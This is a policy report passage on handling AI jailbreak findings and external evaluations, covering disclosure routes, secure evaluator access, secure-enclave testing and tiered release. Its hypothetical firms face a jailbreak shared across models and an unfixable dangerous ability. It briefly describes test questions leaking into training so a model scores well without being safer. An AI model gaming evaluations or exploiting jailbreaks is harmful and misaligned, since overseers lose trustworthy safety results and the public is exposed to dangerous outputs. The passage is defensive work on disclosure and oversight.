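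The student could send one report about the shared jailbreak to CERT/CC and all three developers. If CERT/CC accepted the case and applied its usual 45-day deadline, this would put pressure on Dogwood, but the deadline would fall 15 days before Cedar's fix, so Cedar would have to ask for more time. CERT/CC might also decline the case, since its experience is mainly in software security and it would probably need outside biologists to judge the answers.

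FLARE-AI can't release anyone from a contract. Birch could fill in the form and still have no right to send it.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) report in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly when the system launched. The website selects suitable recipients in advance, and some incident databases publish what they receive. A finder who pasted in a working attack prompt and left the selection unchanged might have to rely on a database's editors to keep it private. It would be safer to send everyone a report without the prompt and give the prompt only to the affected developers.

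The table compares the four proposals for handling reports.

| Proposal | Who receives the report | When secrecy ends | Who decides disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse (Barton-Cooper and Gleave) | All affected developers and relevant government bodies, at the same time | After a limited embargo of unstated length | The clearinghouse sets the grade; the proposal names nobody for appeals |
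| Disclosure Coordination Center (Longpre and Appel) | Affected companies and agencies, then the public | After a delay the center sets | The center handles requests for more time |
| Government process (CNAS) | CAISI and the NSA, then others in government | When the agencies authorise disclosure | The agencies |
| FLARE-AI (Longpre and colleagues) | Whoever the finder selects | FLARE-AI sets no date, so each recipient's rules apply | Each recipient, including CERT/CC if it takes the case |

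### Secure access for evaluators

Evaluators who work with a developer's private systems could leak the model as well as their findings. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the British defence think tank RUSI, proposes a way to manage this risk. It draws on discussions with 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

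The framework has three levels of access. The lowest only lets an evaluator send prompts and read answers. The middle level adds a partial view of the model's workings and some ability to retrain it, and the highest gives full access to its internals. Hurel and colleagues rate each kind of access against risks such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. They rate access to test data and results among the least risky kinds overall, but give it a high risk of accidental exposure because a leak would reveal sensitive findings and methods.

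They then list controls for each risk. Evaluators' staff would go through security screening, and their logins would expire automatically. Evaluators would have to follow agreed rules for storing transcripts, destroy data when the contract required it, and tell the developer about any dangerous ability within a fixed number of hours. Good-faith researchers would get legal protection in return.

For the unfixable ability, these rules would get Birch's warning to Alder quickly and make a leak less likely, but they would help outsiders much less. Hurel and colleagues recommend coordinated disclosure but set no date for telling the public. If Birch also has to destroy its transcript, nobody outside Alder can later check what it contained. Birch could report its working conditions under AEF-1, the standard for evaluators, but readers would know only that the evidence was gone. A third party could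 instead hold a sealed copy and open it only in a dispute. This extra copy could be stolen, but an encrypted transcript that nobody uses day to day is fairly easy to protect.

### Hiding the test from the developer

Evaluators also have information they want to keep private. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to hide. For example, Birch may need to examine the inside of Alder's model, which Alder wants to hide. Alder may want to watch Birch's prompts, which Birch wants to hide, to make sure Birch stays within the agreed limits.

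Birch has good reasons to hide its test questions from Alder. If the questions end up in Alder's training data, a later model may score well only because it has seen them. Alder could also use them to raise the score without making the model safer, and questions about weapons can be dangerous in themselves. But when Birch tests through Alder's service, Alder can read every question. Alder can promise zero data retention, but Birch may have no way to verify it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set.

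Keeping test methods secret can also weaken an evaluation. After an early audit by METR's predecessor, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their methods. Outsiders also can't judge a test whose questions they never see. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could vouch for evaluators, or that a neutral intermediary could see both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets. Developers would have to give up some control to the intermediary, and both sides would have to trust it.

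A technical alternative is the secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts data even while working on it, so that the computer's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test that runs inside one:

1. One side starts the enclave, and the chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software inside. Both sides check the fingerprint.
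2. The developer uploads its model and the evaluator uploads its questions. Each approves the code that the other wants to run. Either side can hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions that can't send data out.
3. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed on, and shuts down.

In an earlier trial, Anthropic and the UK institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that Anthropic could still see the institute's test code. The newer pilot used confidential material. Google supplied its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model, and the questions, on subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, came from an unused part of a safety test called AILuminate. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the questions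 and judged the answers.

The pilot gave weaker guarantees than the full design would. Rewriting Google's code for the enclave would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted that nobody could inspect all of it. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the proof of what was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, as well as the chips' makers. Google also employs half of the paper's authors. Larger models will need many connected enclaves, which the team hasn't tried yet. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now slow the process more than the computing does.

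Even a perfect enclave would only control who sees what during the test. It wouldn't determine what the evaluator may publish or, by itself, prove that customers get the same model. It could also delay a fix. If Birch found the one-week jailbreak in an enclave, Alder would have no record of it in its logs and couldn't start work until Birch reported it. This would make a duty to report within a fixed number of hours even more important.

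Enclaves could be very useful for the shared jailbreak. If Alder, Cedar and Dogwood all agreed, Birch could try the same prompt on their models without showing it to any developer whose model resisted it. For the unfixable ability, Birch could receive the transcript directly, so Alder wouldn't hold the only copy, but Birch would then have to protect its own copy.

### Different detail for different readers

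Most of these arrangements work better if what is disclosed can vary by recipient. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders, who need access to models for different purposes. The same distinction applies to findings. A government may need to know what a model can do, while a university researcher may need the working attack to test whether a fix holds.

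The table shows how tiered release might work with a clearinghouse and narrow NDAs. Its schedule is invented and has a final deadline of 90 days.

| Reader | One-week jailbreak | Shared jailbreak | Unfixable ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected developers | Alder gets everything on day 0 | All three get everything on day 0 | Alder gets the full transcript on day 0 |
| Other developers | A description of the method on day 30 | A warning on day 0 and help testing their own models | The kind of ability on day 7, so they can test for it |
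| Government specialists | A summary on day 0, and the dangerous answers on request | The same | The full transcript on day 0 |
| Vetted researchers | The working attack on day 30, to test the fix | The working attack on day 60, to test Alder's and Cedar's fixes | The transcript in a secure room on day 30, to check Birch's conclusion |
| The public | What the jailbreak unlocked and how long the fix took, on day 7 | The same on day 90, including that Dogwood never replied | On day 90, that specialists have reviewed a serious ability, and when they will do so again |

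The vetted researchers would fill the biggest gap in current practice. METR's readers had to accept its judgement of evidence that only METR and Anthropic had seen. Vetted researchers could have read the same evidence privately and said publicly whether they agreed with METR.

Deciding what to tell the public about the unfixable ability is much harder. Attackers would learn which model to use from a notice that names Alder's, but without the name the notice would be of little use to Alder's customers. It would make sense to withhold the name until other public models can do the same thing, because naming Alder would then help attackers much less.

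### Four objections

A central store of working attacks would be an obvious target for theft. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and FLARE-AI reduces it by not storing reports. But a system that keeps no reports can't publish statistics on how long fixes take, and those statistics are one of the main reasons to have a clearinghouse.

Material also leaks through trusted recipients. Hurel and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared in full on a public file-sharing network after Meta shared it with approved researchers in February 2023. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model.

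A clearinghouse could limit the damage by keeping only the grade, the dates and a hash of each attack, leaving the prompt with the finder and the affected developers, and deleting the dangerous answers after grading. Shared data for training classifiers is harder to protect, because it is useful only if it contains many examples. The clearinghouse could at least wait to add each attack until the affected developers had blocked it.

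The second objection is that vetting shuts people out. Identity checks would exclude finders who work under a pseudonym and might exclude people from countries that a US body distrusts. There are good reasons to check people who receive dangerous material but weaker reasons to check people who submit it, so a clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports and require identification only for payment or access to other people's findings. Evaluators would find checks harder to avoid. Hurel and colleagues recommend a mandatory security assessment before access, which a large consultancy would pass more easily than a four-person firm like Birch. Developers could help by lending evaluators secure equipment, as OpenAI does for Transluce.

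Developers may also refuse to take part if they dislike the terms, since outside testing is voluntary, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. Dogwood can ignore an email from FLARE-AI as easily as one from the student. A clearinghouse that depends on developers for its bounties may hesitate to annoy them, so it would be better to collect the money in advance and give funders no say over individual cases. When a vendor doesn't respond, CERT/CC publishes without its consent. The clearinghouse could publish a summary in the same way, but if Dogwood's customers didn't care, only a law could make Dogwood respond.

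A deadline works because the developer can make publication safer by fixing the problem first. Alder can't do this for the unfixable ability, and publishing the transcript on day 90 would mainly help attackers. The deadline could instead trigger a review by a panel that Alder doesn't control. The panel would check whether anything had changed, such as a better safeguard or a rival model with the same ability, and then either release more detail or extend the secrecy for a fixed period. The public would learn how many extensions the panel had granted. Some findings might stay secret for years, but only if Alder kept persuading the panel that they should.
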